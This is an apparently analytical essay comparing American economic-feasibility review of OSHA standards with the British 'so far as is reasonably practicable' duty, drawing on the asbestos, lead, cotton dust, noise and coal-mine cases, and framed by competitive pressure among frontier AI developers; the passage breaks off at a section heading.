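# Industry-Wide Economic Feasibility in OSHA Standard Setting, and Competitive Pressure Among AI Developers

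## Two legal limits on the cost of safety

A firm that pays to protect people from its industry's hazards may lose business to competitors that do not. Legislators who want safer workplaces therefore have to decide whether that loss, or the prospect of it, excuses the firm from paying. American and British law limit the cost of required safety measures in different ways. Under the American test, economic feasibility, the cost of a safety standard must not threaten the existence of the industry it covers or its competitive structure, meaning the number and relative strength of its firms. Under the British test, reasonable practicability, an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

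The US Congress considered the competitive problem when it passed its workplace safety law in 1970. A Senate committee reported that many employers took exemplary care, but that "their efforts are too often undercut by those who are not so concerned". It also said that many employers, particularly smaller ones, could not make the necessary investment and "survive competitively, unless all are compelled to do so". The Supreme Court quoted both remarks in its 1981 cotton dust ruling, which Justia publishes. The second remark is more important. A cost that would ruin a firm acting alone may be bearable when every rival pays it too, because they can all raise their prices. Senator Yarborough, a co-sponsor of the Senate bill, expected these price increases: "We know the costs would be put into consumer goods". Even when every firm must pay, some are so weak, or so far behind on safety, that a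 cost the rest can bear will close them, and legislators have to decide about those firms too.

The same question now arises for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Safeguards such as testing, security, filters against misuse and delays take money and time, and a rival that skips them may reach customers first. Some developers' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards when a rival has a similar model with weaker ones. Legislators did not design either workplace test for this situation. The American test protects employees from harmful exposures at work, whereas most of the people whom an AI model might harm do not work for the developer. The tests are still of interest because courts and regulators have spent decades hearing and answering firms' claims that safety costs too much.

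### The American Act and section 6(b)(5)

Before 1970, the states made most workplace safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), within the Department of Labor, to set and enforce national standards. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), cites a former Secretary of Labor's testimony to Congress that there were 20% more disabling injuries at work in 1970 than in 1958. The Act covers private employers with even one employee, if their business affects interstate commerce. Under its general duty clause, they must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. They must also obey OSHA's standards.

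A standard is a rule that binds every employer it covers. To make one, the Secretary of Labor, acting through OSHA, must publish a proposal, take written comments and hold a hearing if someone objects and requests one. Anyone the final standard may harm then has about two months to challenge it in a federal appeals court, which must accept the Secretary's findings if substantial evidence supports them. The process takes months on paper, but the standards OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years, according to government auditors cited by the Congressional Research Service.

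Section 6(b)(5) of the Act, which appears in full in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, gives the Secretary a more exact instruction for regulating "toxic materials or harmful physical agents". The standard must be the one that, "to the extent feasible", best protects every employee from material impairment of health, including those exposed to the hazard regularly throughout their working lives. The core of such a standard is usually a permissible exposure limit (PEL), the highest average concentration of a substance in workplace air that OSHA allows. Because of the words "to the extent feasible", OSHA may not demand more protection than is feasible or settle for less.

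Those words went through several drafts. The House committee's version required standards to assure that no employee would suffer any impairment of health or any loss of life expectancy, with no limit of feasibility. Senator Javits had the Senate committee add the word "feasibly", since without it someone might read the bill as a demand for absolute safety. Senator Dominick thought the danger remained, and warned that the sentence, taken literally, could "close every business in this nation". He tried to delete it, and when that failed he worked out a compromise with Javits and Senator Williams, the bill's sponsor. The compromise, which became law, covers only toxic materials and harmful physical agents, concerns only "material" impairment, and keeps the limit of feasibility.

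A standard must be technologically as well as economically feasible. This means a typical firm can probably meet it in most of its operations, using methods that exist or are within reach. Judges developed the test for economic feasibility mainly in the cotton dust ruling and in Wright's opinion in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, which concerned OSHA's lead standard.

Dominick's compromise left most ordinary accidents outside section 6(b)(5), but this became clear only after a lawsuit. In 1989 OSHA issued a rule on machines that may start up while someone is servicing them. Employers generally had to lock the power off, and could use a warning tag instead only if they showed that it was equally safe. The United Auto Workers union wanted a stricter rule. It argued that a moving machine is a "harmful physical agent", so OSHA had to go as far as was feasible. OSHA replied that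 the phrase covers hidden hazards, such as carcinogens, whose effects build up slowly. Williams (1991), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *International Union, UAW v. OSHA*, accepted OSHA's reading. Members of Congress had used the phrase for things like severe noise and vibration, and elsewhere in the Act it appears beside words such as "exposure" and "concentrations", which fit poorly with hazards like saw blades. Applying the phrase to every dangerous machine would also have made Dominick's narrowing amendment pointless.

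For ordinary safety rules, then, OSHA has only the Act's general definition, which requires a standard to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate". In the machine case OSHA treated feasibility as an upper limit on such rules, so it could make them as strict as an industry could bear or much less strict. Williams thought this left the agency far too much choice and sent the rule back for a better explanation. The same court accepted the new explanation in 1994, according to a footnote in *General Motors Corporation*, a later OSHA enforcement case. The full obligation to protect people as far as an industry can afford therefore applies only to toxic substances and similar hazards, and extending it to anything else is an argument by analogy.

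Before cost is considered, OSHA must meet a separate requirement to show that a risk is significant. In 1980 the Supreme Court declined to reinstate OSHA's benzene standard, which had cut the limit from ten parts per million to one on the assumption that no amount of a carcinogen is safe. Stevens (1980) wrote for a plurality in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that the Secretary must first find a "significant risk" that a new standard would remove or reduce. In a passage that only two other justices joined, he called a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, and said that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

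### The British duty

Britain passed its own general workplace safety law four years after the American one and structured it differently. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires the employer to run its business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, other people it may affect are not exposed to health or safety risks. People who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work have a similar duty to make sure it is safe.

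The general duty applies whether or not a regulator has written a standard, and it treats toxic vapours and moving machines the same way. The Act lists some of the things an employer must attend to, such as machinery, the handling of substances, training and safe exits, and attaches the same qualifying phrase to each. It also covers more people than section 6(b)(5), which concerns only employees.

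Regulators usually shorten the phrase to SFAIRP, or speak of keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own staff, treats the two terms as interchangeable. It takes their meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, under which a safety measure is required unless the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

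The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the same duty at nuclear sites. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) calls duties of this kind "goal-based", since they set an aim and usually leave the employer to choose the means. It contrasts them with prescriptive duties, such as a fixed numerical limit on a radiation dose. A PEL is also prescriptive, so an American employer can look up the number and measure the air. A British employer subject only to the general duty must decide what is reasonably practicable at its own site and be ready to defend that decision.

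### A rule for many firms and a judgement on one

The two tests are also applied at different times and by different bodies. OSHA applies economic feasibility while it is writing a rule. The evidence covers a whole industry and can be extensive; the cotton dust record ran to about 105,000 pages. If the industry sues, the judges consider whether the record supports OSHA's findings about the industry. They do not examine each mill's accounts to see which mills will survive.

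Once the standard is in force, a single firm has little scope to object that it cannot afford to comply. Section 6(b)(6), as OSHA reproduces it, lets an employer apply for a temporary variance only if it cannot get the staff, materials or equipment, or finish the building work, in time. The employer must also be doing everything available to protect its employees in the meantime, and have an effective programme for coming into compliance. The variance lasts for a year at most, and the Secretary can renew it no more than twice. The members of Congress who settled the final text stated that economic hardship was not to count, according to a footnote in Justia's text of the cotton dust ruling. They provided loans for small businesses. A firm can get a permanent variance if it shows that its own methods are as safe as the standard, but not merely because compliance is expensive. A firm therefore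 needs to raise objections about cost while OSHA is still writing the rule, when its costs are considered as part of the industry's.

In Britain the general duty already binds every employer, and the question is whether a particular duty holder (the regulators' term for whoever owes the duty) should take a particular measure. The duty holder decides first, but an inspector may disagree, and a court may make the final decision. Because the duty is continuing, the answer can change with new equipment or new knowledge of the hazard. The relevant cost is that of the measure, and ONR disregards whether the particular duty holder can afford it.

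The contrast is somewhat blurred, because American law also considers feasibility in cases against single employers, and British regulators also consider reasonable practicability when they propose common rules. To prove a breach of the American general duty clause, the Congressional Research Service explains, the government must show that there was a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible means existed to remove it or materially reduce it. Some American standards also allow for one employer's difficulties. A cotton mill did not have to meet the dust limit through ventilation and better work practices if it could prove that those means were infeasible. In Britain, HSE describes a policy of basing proposed regulations and codes on what is reasonably practicable, unless an international measure requires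 something else. In most cases, its inspectors compare what a firm does with the good practice that HSE already accepts for similar circumstances. Still, section 6(b)(5) tells the regulator how to set standards, whereas the British general duty applies directly to businesses.

A hypothetical example shows how easily this can spoil a comparison. Suppose twenty plants use the same solvent, and a system to extract the fumes would cost $200,000 at each of nineteen plants but $2 million at the twentieth, which is in an old and awkward building. An agency applying the American test would consider whether the industry could afford the total cost of $5.8 million and remain competitive. If so, the standard is economically feasible, and the owner of the old plant must comply or close. A British inspector at the old plant would weigh that plant's $2 million cost against the harm that extraction would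 prevent there. The owner might well not have to install the system if few people work in the building and the fumes are thin, but must install it if the danger is grave, however poor the business is.

Those British outcomes don't show whether British law is more lenient than American law or equally strict, because the agency was deciding about twenty plants before any rule existed, while the inspector was deciding about one plant under a duty already in force. A fair comparison would apply both tests to the same task, either writing a common rule or deciding what a single firm must do.

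## The US view: the industry must survive, not every firm

Section 6(b)(5) requires OSHA to protect employees "to the extent feasible", but it does not specify whose finances determine feasibility. Courts settled most of that question between 1974 and 1981, in cases about asbestos, lead and cotton dust.

### Asbestos and the employer who lagged behind

Unions brought the asbestos case. In 1972 the Secretary of Labor limited asbestos in workplace air to five fibres per millilitre, falling to two in July 1976. NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace health, had recommended that the lower limit apply from July 1974. The unions argued that the Secretary had granted the two extra years for economic reasons, and that the Act did not allow this.

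McGowan (1974) rejected that argument in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson*, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington. He said that a prohibitively expensive standard is not feasible in the ordinary sense of the word, and that Congress did not seem to have meant to protect employees "by putting their employers out of business". But he limited this concession so that stubborn employers could not use it to escape the Act. A standard can be feasible even if it is a financial burden, cuts into profits, or closes a firm. He thought the Act allowed for the "economic demise" of an employer that had lagged behind the rest of its industry on health and safety and so could not afford to comply as quickly as the others.

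The employer in that passage is short of money because of its own past neglect. Its rivals have already paid for some of their ventilation, while it must now buy everything at once. McGowan did not discuss a careful firm that is simply poor. He said economic feasibility becomes a more pressing problem as the damage spreads through an industry, and he gave some tentative examples. If only a few leading firms could make the changes quickly, OSHA might have to allow more time, because those firms could otherwise gain too much of the market. OSHA could also consider whether a standard would leave an industry unable to compete with imports or substitute products. Industry witnesses had predicted that asbestos manufacturers would lose out to both.

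### Cotton dust: "capable of being done"

By the time the Supreme Court ruled on the cotton dust standard in 1981, everybody in the case accepted that a standard had to be affordable in some sense. The mill owners argued that OSHA must also show a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and its benefits.

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung disease. By one estimate, at least 35,000 working and retired mill employees, one in twelve, had its most disabling form. OSHA set a permissible exposure limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre for yarn manufacturing. The industry had proposed 500, a level at which a quarter of workers would have developed at least the mildest grade of the disease. At 200, about one in eight still would. A union had asked for 100, but OSHA refused because it thought the industry lacked the technology to meet it.

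Five justices sided with OSHA and three dissented. Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on dictionaries to define "feasible" as "capable of being done". On this reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote the Act, and had put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make the protection unachievable. Brennan observed that when Congress wanted an agency to weigh costs and benefits itself, it had said so, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which supports projects whose benefits exceed their estimated costs.

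The mill owners also relied on the Act's general definition of a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate". Brennan accepted that these words, taken alone, might allow some balancing of costs and benefits. But suppose that cost-benefit analysis favoured a limit of 1,000 micrograms and the industry could feasibly reach 500. If the general definition controlled, OSHA would have to choose 1,000, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect. Brennan gave the definition a smaller role. For example, it might stop OSHA from requiring five respirators for a worker merely because the industry could afford them, if one would protect the worker just as well.

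Under the ruling, OSHA need not carry out a cost-benefit analysis for a section 6(b)(5) standard. Whether OSHA may choose to do so is less clear. Brennan wrote that a standard resting on a different balance from the one Congress struck would be inconsistent with the Act, which sounds like a prohibition. Rehnquist, dissenting, inferred from other parts of the opinion that OSHA was free to do the analysis. His more basic objection was that Congress had used "feasible" to cover up a disagreement it could not resolve, and had unconstitutionally passed a legislator's decision to an unelected official. He asked why the word should not include political feasibility as well.

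Rehnquist had a point, at least about economic feasibility. The dictionary definition rules out the impossible but does not specify when a cost becomes impossible for an industry. When the mill owners petitioned the Court to hear the case, they asked whether a standard was economically feasible merely because it would not put the industry out of business. In footnote 55 the majority declined to answer. OSHA had found that some marginal employers might shut down but that the industry as a whole would not be threatened. The majority took this to mean that the industry would "maintain long-term profitability and competitiveness", so it did not have to decide whether a standard that threatened either could still be feasible.

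A standard is economically feasible if the industry stays profitable and competitive, and no court has suggested that OSHA may destroy an industry. The Supreme Court's footnote leaves open whether OSHA may impose a standard between these two extremes, under which an industry survives with permanently thin profits or slowly loses ground to foreign producers.

OSHA can lose a court challenge over economic feasibility. The appeals court that upheld the cotton dust standard for the mills sent the part covering the cottonseed oil industry back to the agency, because the record did not adequately show that it was economically feasible there.

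### What OSHA had to show for lead

Wright's 1980 opinion in the lead case contains the more practical test. OSHA had cut the PEL for lead from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, with a different timetable for each major industry. The Lead Industries Association argued that the new limit was infeasible.

The earlier standards puzzled Wright. The cotton dust standard, for example, excused mills from infeasible controls and let them make up the shortfall with respirators. He asked how a standard that demands only what is feasible could ever be infeasible. The lead standard posed the opposite problem, because OSHA had left out the word "feasible" and declared that any employer who failed to meet the limit without relying on respirators was in violation. The trade group concluded that OSHA must prove that every workplace could comply.

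Wright solved both problems by splitting the inquiry into two stages. When an industry challenges a new standard, OSHA only has to show that the standard is feasible in general. If it succeeds, firms in that industry are presumed able to comply, and a firm that later says it cannot must prove it.

To establish technological feasibility, OSHA need only show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can comply in most of its operations. The equipment can still be at the concept stage if firms could reasonably refine and adopt it before the deadline. Among the primary smelters, which extract lead from ore, one plant already came close to the new limit in its refining operation. OSHA conceded that workers would probably still need respirators for drossing, the removal of a hardened crust from molten lead. Wright held that a few such operations did not make the standard infeasible for the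 industry, although a firm would face a weaker presumption against it in those operations.

To show that a standard is economically feasible, OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of its costs and show a reasonable likelihood that they will not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, "even if it does portend disaster for some marginal firms". Marginal firms are those too weak or too far behind on safety to survive the standard. Judges must compare the total cost with the industry's profits and its ability to raise prices, so a large total does not by itself make a standard infeasible. OSHA may start from the industry's estimates and correct them, provided it explains each correction.

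Wright added a safeguard for employers, who might otherwise spend heavily because OSHA guessed wrong about new technology. OSHA must also show that the equipment would reduce exposure significantly even if it failed to reach the PEL.

The secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old car batteries, show how much loss this test allows. One of OSHA's consultants had predicted that the standard would close 15% of the industry over 35 years, and had described many of the smelters as marginal and inefficient. The trade group said that the cleanest available process, a Danish one, was of little use to plants producing under 20,000 tons a year. Wright replied that OSHA could expect many small plants to comply in other ways, and could also conclude that losing some small firms would not make the standard infeasible in such an unconcentrated industry, which had somewhere between 40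 and 140 plants.

Wright quoted McGowan's passage on economic demise, but his own test goes further, because it can also close marginal firms that have not neglected anyone's health. A small smelter might close merely because the best equipment comes only in large sizes. McGowan's employer is responsible for its own failure, whereas the smelter's owner loses the business because Congress valued workers' health above the survival of any one firm. Wright's test is harsher, but it follows more directly from section 6(b)(5), which requires OSHA to protect every employee, including those who work for weak firms.

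### Relief after the standard takes effect

OSHA's predictions may be wrong, so Wright described several ways for employers to get relief later. In each case, an employer whose engineering controls are inadequate can go back to respirators, so its workers keep some protection.

An employer that needs more time can ask for a temporary variance, though Wright noted that these variances suit an isolated employer better than an entire industry. An employer that OSHA cites for a violation can also argue in its defence that the standard has proved technologically infeasible for that operation.

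A cited employer can go further and argue that the standard has proved infeasible for all similar companies. If the difficulty is technological, the employer must be typical of the industry, or large enough to prove that it has made every possible effort. If the difficulty is economic, the employer can either use its own experience to prove that no employer could afford to comply, or prove that its own demise "would wreck the competitive structure of the industry". Employers can also petition OSHA to write a new rule. Wright thought that if experience had plainly disproved a standard's feasibility, a court might be able to stop OSHA from refusing the petition.

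The defence based on a firm's own demise fits awkwardly with the rest of the test, because here the fate of one company can matter. Four companies did all the primary smelting in the United States, so the loss of one might seriously weaken competition, although recycled and imported lead would limit the damage. Battery making had 138 firms, and the seven largest produced 90% of the batteries. One of the other 131 could hardly claim that its closure would seriously weaken competition. The defence is therefore most useful to large firms in concentrated industries, which are often the ones best able to pay. The firm bears the burden of proof, but Wright did not say how much damage to competition it must show, and he gave no example of a firm that had succeeded with this argument.

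McGowan had already noted the danger of a firm too important to fail, in a footnote that drew on a case about car emissions under the Clean Air Act. The court in that case thought each of the three big American carmakers was so large and important to the economy that it could probably get the emission limits relaxed if it failed to meet them. By then the other manufacturers might have fitted their cars with control devices that made the cars less efficient to run, giving the company that had fallen behind an advantage. The court therefore wanted assurance, before the limits took effect, that all the major producers could meet them. That requirement protects the firms that comply, but it also lets the slowest major producer delay the standard for everyone.

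### Why all must pay, and at the same time

The best argument for judging the industry rather than the firm comes from the Senate committee's remark in 1970 that many employers could not invest in safety and survive unless all employers had to invest. Suppose ten mills sell cloth at $1.00 a yard, at a profit of two cents, and dust control would cost three cents a yard. A mill that installs it alone must either lose a cent on every yard or charge $1.03 and lose its customers to the other nine, so it cannot afford dust control on its own. But if the law requires all ten mills to install it, the price can rise towards $1.03 and restore most of the profit, although customers will buy somewhat less cloth.

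The owner's statement was true, and it is still a poor guide to whether a common standard is feasible.

The example also shows why exempting firms that say they can't afford to comply would be a mistake. An exempt mill could charge $1.02, make four cents a yard and take customers from the nine mills that complied. Those mills would then have good reason to seek exemptions too. Some mills may really be unable to afford the controls. A mill in an old building where dust control costs six cents a yard would lose a cent a yard even at the new price of $1.03. Under the American test, the closure of a marginal firm like this does not make the standard infeasible.

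The argument is weaker where some competitors are outside the law's reach. Foreign mills and manufacturers of synthetic fibres did not have to control cotton dust. OSHA's consultants thought this mattered little, because trade agreements already restricted textile imports and because cotton and synthetics competed mostly on things other than price. Such competition might matter more in another industry. Congress knew about the problem. Representative Dent said he was "very much disturbed" about adding to production costs, given the threats from abroad, but was more concerned for the workers.

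A common standard can also cost some firms more than others. The consultants expected smaller textile companies to have more trouble financing the equipment, even though the Senate committee had particularly wanted to help smaller employers. A common standard removes the disadvantage of being the only firm to invest, but some small firms may still be unable to find the money.

The same reasoning applies to deadlines. A mill that must comply four years before its rival bears the cost alone until the rival's deadline. Wright, relying on McGowan, concluded that a reasonable compliance period makes a standard easier to afford, and that a common deadline for competing parts of an industry can prevent harm to competition.

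In the asbestos case, the Secretary had set a single date for all workplaces to meet the lower limit. McGowan accepted a single date within an industry, since nothing in the record showed that OSHA could practicably set one for each employer, but he wanted a better explanation for applying the same date to every industry. One expert had said that plants making asbestos cement could comply almost immediately, while asbestos textile mills would need more than two years. If two industries do not compete, an earlier date for one gives the other no advantage, and a late date for both may expose some workers unnecessarily. McGowan sent this part of the standard back to the Secretary.

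The lead case was harder, because OSHA had set different deadlines for industries that did compete. Primary smelters had ten years to reach 50 micrograms, while secondary smelters, which recycle lead, had five. The recyclers' trade association complained that this disadvantaged its members. OSHA replied that the two groups competed for only part of their output. About half of the recyclers' production was hard lead, which the primary smelters hardly made, and battery manufacturers and other lead users owned many of the recycling plants. OSHA also expected the primary smelters, which set the market price, to raise it enough to cover much of the recyclers' costs. Wright thought that the recyclers might still be at some disadvantage and that he might have weighed the evidence differently, but he upheld the timetable because the disadvantage would not be fatal. OSHA can therefore set a common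 deadline to protect competition, but it can also set different ones if the industry will survive.

A common deadline may prolong workers' exposure to a hazard, since it has to allow for the slower firms. The director of NIOSH had recommended that plants able to reach the lower asbestos limit before 1976 be required to do so, and that OSHA forbid cleaner plants from letting their air get worse. The Secretary chose a single date anyway. McGowan acknowledged that the delay might expose employees to some additional risk of disease.

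### When one firm's finances count

OSHA sometimes has to consider an individual firm's finances. Some of its standards, including the noise standard, require "feasible" controls even though OSHA never studied whether the industries they cover could afford them. The noise standard came from an older law on government contractors, and OSHA adopted it under a provision that let the Secretary adopt existing federal rules without the usual procedure during the Act's first two years. Because OSHA had made no finding about any industry, a cited employer had no presumption of feasibility to overcome.

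The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission decided *Sun Ship, Inc* (1982) against this background. The Commission is a three-member body, independent of OSHA, that decides employers' challenges to citations. In 1975 an inspector at a shipyard in Chester, Pennsylvania, found that a blacksmith who ground steel hatch rings was exposed to about one and a half times the permitted noise. OSHA's expert proposed a muffler for the grinder and a wooden workbench with clamps, which together would cost about $2,500. The company objected that OSHA had not counted indirect costs, such as lost productivity. It relied on a 1976 decision in which the Commission had read "feasible" in the noise standard to require weighing costs against benefits.

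Two of the three commissioners overruled the 1976 decision because the Supreme Court had since given "feasible" its ordinary meaning in the cotton dust case. They then adapted the industry test to a single firm, so that controls would generally be economically infeasible if their cost seriously jeopardised the cited employer's long-term profitability and competitiveness. They took an exception from McGowan, under which an employer could not rely on its poverty if it was poor because it had lagged behind its industry on safety. OSHA had to prove that the employer either could afford the controls or had lagged behind in this way, but under the lead standard the burden of proof would have been on the employer.

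Sun Ship had annual sales of more than $100 million, so the commissioners readily found that it could afford $2,500. They held that OSHA had made an initial case and sent the matter back for further proceedings. They added that if controls would cause real hardship, they would consider giving the employer more time before calling the controls infeasible.

The two tests differ most for a firm that is poor but has not neglected safety. Its poverty is no defence under Wright's test unless its closure would wreck the industry's competitive structure, but *Sun Ship* would let it rely on ear protection instead of the expensive noise controls. Neither test excuses a firm that has lagged behind on safety.

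Rowland, the chairman of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, dissented. He complained that commissioners had now put forward four different readings of "feasible" in the noise standard, and argued that it was too vague to enforce. He said every noise case would become a small rulemaking, without the evidence about whole industries that a proper rulemaking collects. He also pointed out that the blacksmith had been wearing earplugs. A month earlier, a federal appeals court had contradicted the majority's position by upholding the cost-benefit reading in another noise case. The Commission openly declined to follow that decision.

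In 1984, in a case against the paint company Sherwin-Williams, the Commission abandoned *Sun Ship* and went back to weighing costs against benefits under the noise standard. In 2010, OSHA proposed to enforce that standard using the Supreme Court's definition of "feasible", but it withdrew the proposal early the next year. The dispute concerned a rule that OSHA had inherited, and it did not change Wright's test for new section 6(b)(5) standards.

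## The UK view: each measure is weighed against its risk

British law compares each safety measure with the risk it would reduce, and has no counterpart to Wright's inquiry into an industry's profits and prices. The British test comes from a 1949 coal mining case, 25 years before the Health and Safety at Work Act.

### Risk on one scale, sacrifice on the other

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage that miners use to reach their work). An owner sued for breaching this seemingly absolute duty could still escape liability by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach, according to a case summary by CASCAIDr (2017), a legal advice charity.

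In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Asquith (1949) said that such an owner must make a "computation", with the amount of risk on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith wanted the owner to make the computation before any accident, a point that Bampton (2025) repeats in a conference talk on the test. Whether a death later occurs therefore does not prove whether the owner chose well.

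British employers carry a heavier burden of proof than American ones, since OSHA must first show that a standard is feasible. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, once the prosecutor has shown that people were exposed to a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, according to Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor who think the British test is too strict.

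Regulators have worked out much of what counts as a measure's cost and what counts as the risk it is weighed against. ONR lets a duty holder count the price of equipment, installation and training, as well as profit lost while a plant is shut. If the plant was going to shut for maintenance anyway, only the extra days count. Bampton explains that any savings the measure brings the firm are subtracted from the total cost. To estimate the risk, analysts usually multiply the likelihood of an accident by the harm it would do, valued in money. HSE includes the cost of evacuations and food bans in that harm.

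No regulator has a formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE tells its staff to judge case by case, and says that for a given benefit the ratio of cost to benefit can be higher where the risk is higher. The rules of thumb date from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested that a duty holder might have to spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers. For the public, he suggested about twice the benefit where the risk was low and about ten times where it was high.

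Suppose a chemical plant could fit an automatic shut-off valve to a chlorine tank. Over 20 years the valve would cost £160,000 and save £10,000 worth of chlorine, so the net sacrifice is £150,000. It would cut the yearly chance of a leak that kills ten neighbours by one in 10,000, preventing an average of 0.02 deaths over its life (10 × 1/10,000 × 20). HSE used to value a prevented death at about £1.65 million, a 2008 figure in its since-withdrawn circular on major chemical hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. At that value, and leaving out injuries, clean-up and discounting, the benefit is £33,000, so the net cost is about four and a half times the benefit.

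If the neighbours otherwise face little risk, a factor of two puts the limit at £66,000 and the owner need not fit the valve. If the rest of the site already exposes them to a high risk, a factor of ten puts the limit at £330,000 and the owner must fit it. An ordinary cost-benefit test would set the limit at £33,000 in both cases.

In the withdrawn circular, HSE said the factor on its sliding scale could not be less than one, because that would mean a bias against safety. The factor rose with the risk, perhaps to ten, until the risk became intolerable and the operator had to act almost regardless of cost. HSE conceded that it was still unclear how the factor should change as the risk increased.

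These figures can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. If a leak were three times as likely as the owner had estimated, and the valve cut that chance by the same proportion, the benefit would be £99,000. The owner would then have to fit the valve even at a factor of two. HSE wants duty holders to test their assumptions in this way, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving a measure out. ONR considers the judgement mainly qualitative and in most cases does not expect a cost-benefit analysis. Its inspectors first ask what more the firm could do, and then why it should not do it.

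### What a firm can afford and what its rivals do

The valve calculation leaves out the owner's finances, because ONR disregards ability to pay and holds every duty holder to the same standard, whatever its size. The Court of Appeal took the same view in *R v Howe and Son*, a 1999 sentencing case that Elliott and Appleby quote. It said that a company's size and financial strength "cannot affect the degree of care that is required in matters of safety", because otherwise a small firm's workers might be in more danger than a large firm's. ONR makes a small allowance for firms that lack the means to do everything at once, because that lack can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble". A marginal firm therefore fares about as badly as it would under Wright's test. But the poverty of a whole industry, which could defeat an American standard, gives a British employer no defence.

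Competitors affect the duty mainly through relevant good practice, meaning controls that a UK regulator accepts as normally enough to meet the duty in similar circumstances. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written for the nuclear industry, treats following established good practice as the usual way to meet the duty, so most firms never need to value a life or choose a factor.

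ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Codes that a regulator has formally approved come first, followed by regulators' published guidance. Documents from standards bodies, professional institutes and industry groups come next, and an industry's unwritten but well-established practices come last.

A firm's rivals can raise the standard it must meet. Suppose most chlorine plants start fitting shut-off valves, and an industry body writes the valve into a code that regulators accept. An owner who could previously have declined the valve at a factor of two now has little basis for refusing it, because HSE does not let a duty holder use cost-benefit analysis to undermine good practice. The plant's age is only a partial excuse. ONR expects owners of old facilities to compare them with modern practice and to look for partial improvements if they cannot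 reasonably meet it.

This takes time, because ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice and does not normally ask for the best. One firm's unusually careful methods do not bind other firms until those methods become established. Good practice is not itself law, and a duty holder can use another method if it controls the risk equally well. ONR's 2026 policy on the subject describes relevant good practice as a regulatory concept that no law prescribes, according to Wangmo (2026), *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

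Under ONR's definition, an industry could not lower the standard even if all its firms were careless, because a practice counts as good only if it reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a cheap and effective guard exists and nobody in the trade uses it, the trade's usual practice does not meet that definition. Inspectors can also look elsewhere for a better example. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) said that nuclear duty holders should identify good practice for themselves, including in other high-hazard industries.

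Enforcement is harder in a careless industry, though, because the inspector may have no published code to point to. Somebody must then work out from first principles how large the risk is and what else the firm could do about it. The law still puts the burden of proof on the employer, but the inspector has to know enough to question the employer's answer.

An undemanding official standard can also protect employers in court, as it did in the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 1989. The dispute concerned hearing loss among workers exposed to average noise of between 85 and 90 decibels (Woods, *Case Comment*, 2011). The Department of Employment's 1972 code of practice used a limit of 90 decibels. The court ruled for the employers by three votes to two, accepting that they had been entitled to rely on the code (UKSC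 Blog, *New Judgment*, 2011).

A government department had told the knitting firms what noise level to aim for, so they were not relying only on one another's example. *Baker* is therefore better authority for relying on lax official guidance than on lax industry habits. The case was also a claim for compensation over past exposure, and an inspector who tells a factory to install quieter machines next year is not bound by what seemed reasonable in 1972.

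### Sales lost to a less careful rival

A firm that adopts a safety measure may lose customers as well as pay for the measure. The plant with the high-risk neighbours, which must spend up to £330,000, might find that fitting the valve makes its chlorine more expensive and lose £200,000 in profit to a rival without one. If that loss counts as part of the sacrifice, the sacrifice rises from £150,000 to £350,000, and the owner no longer has to fit the valve.

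Whether profit lost to a competitor counts as a cost is unsettled. Asquith spoke only of money, time or trouble, and HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count. The owner's best argument is that ONR already counts profit lost during a shutdown, and that profit lost to a competitor is also money the owner would have kept without the valve.

However, the shutdown is part of fitting the valve, whereas the lost sales depend on someone else's decisions. ONR limits the sacrifice to the costs of implementing the measure, and excludes sacrifices outside the duty holder's own undertaking. It wrote that exclusion with neighbouring nuclear sites in mind, so the exclusion suggests a narrow reading but doesn't settle the matter. The reasoning in *Howe* also supports a narrow reading. If lost sales counted, workers and neighbours would get less protection wherever a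 firm had careless competitors.

A British rival owes the same duty. If the valve is reasonably practicable at its plant too, a rival that takes customers by going without it is breaking the law, and a court would probably be reluctant to accept that offence as the first firm's excuse. This reasoning does not apply when the rival is abroad. Elliott and Appleby complain that the test of gross disproportion may force British firms into "irrational and uncompetitive expenditure". Their complaint would be much weaker if firms could already count lost sales against a measure, so it is slim evidence that a court would not let them.

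### The dispute over "gross"

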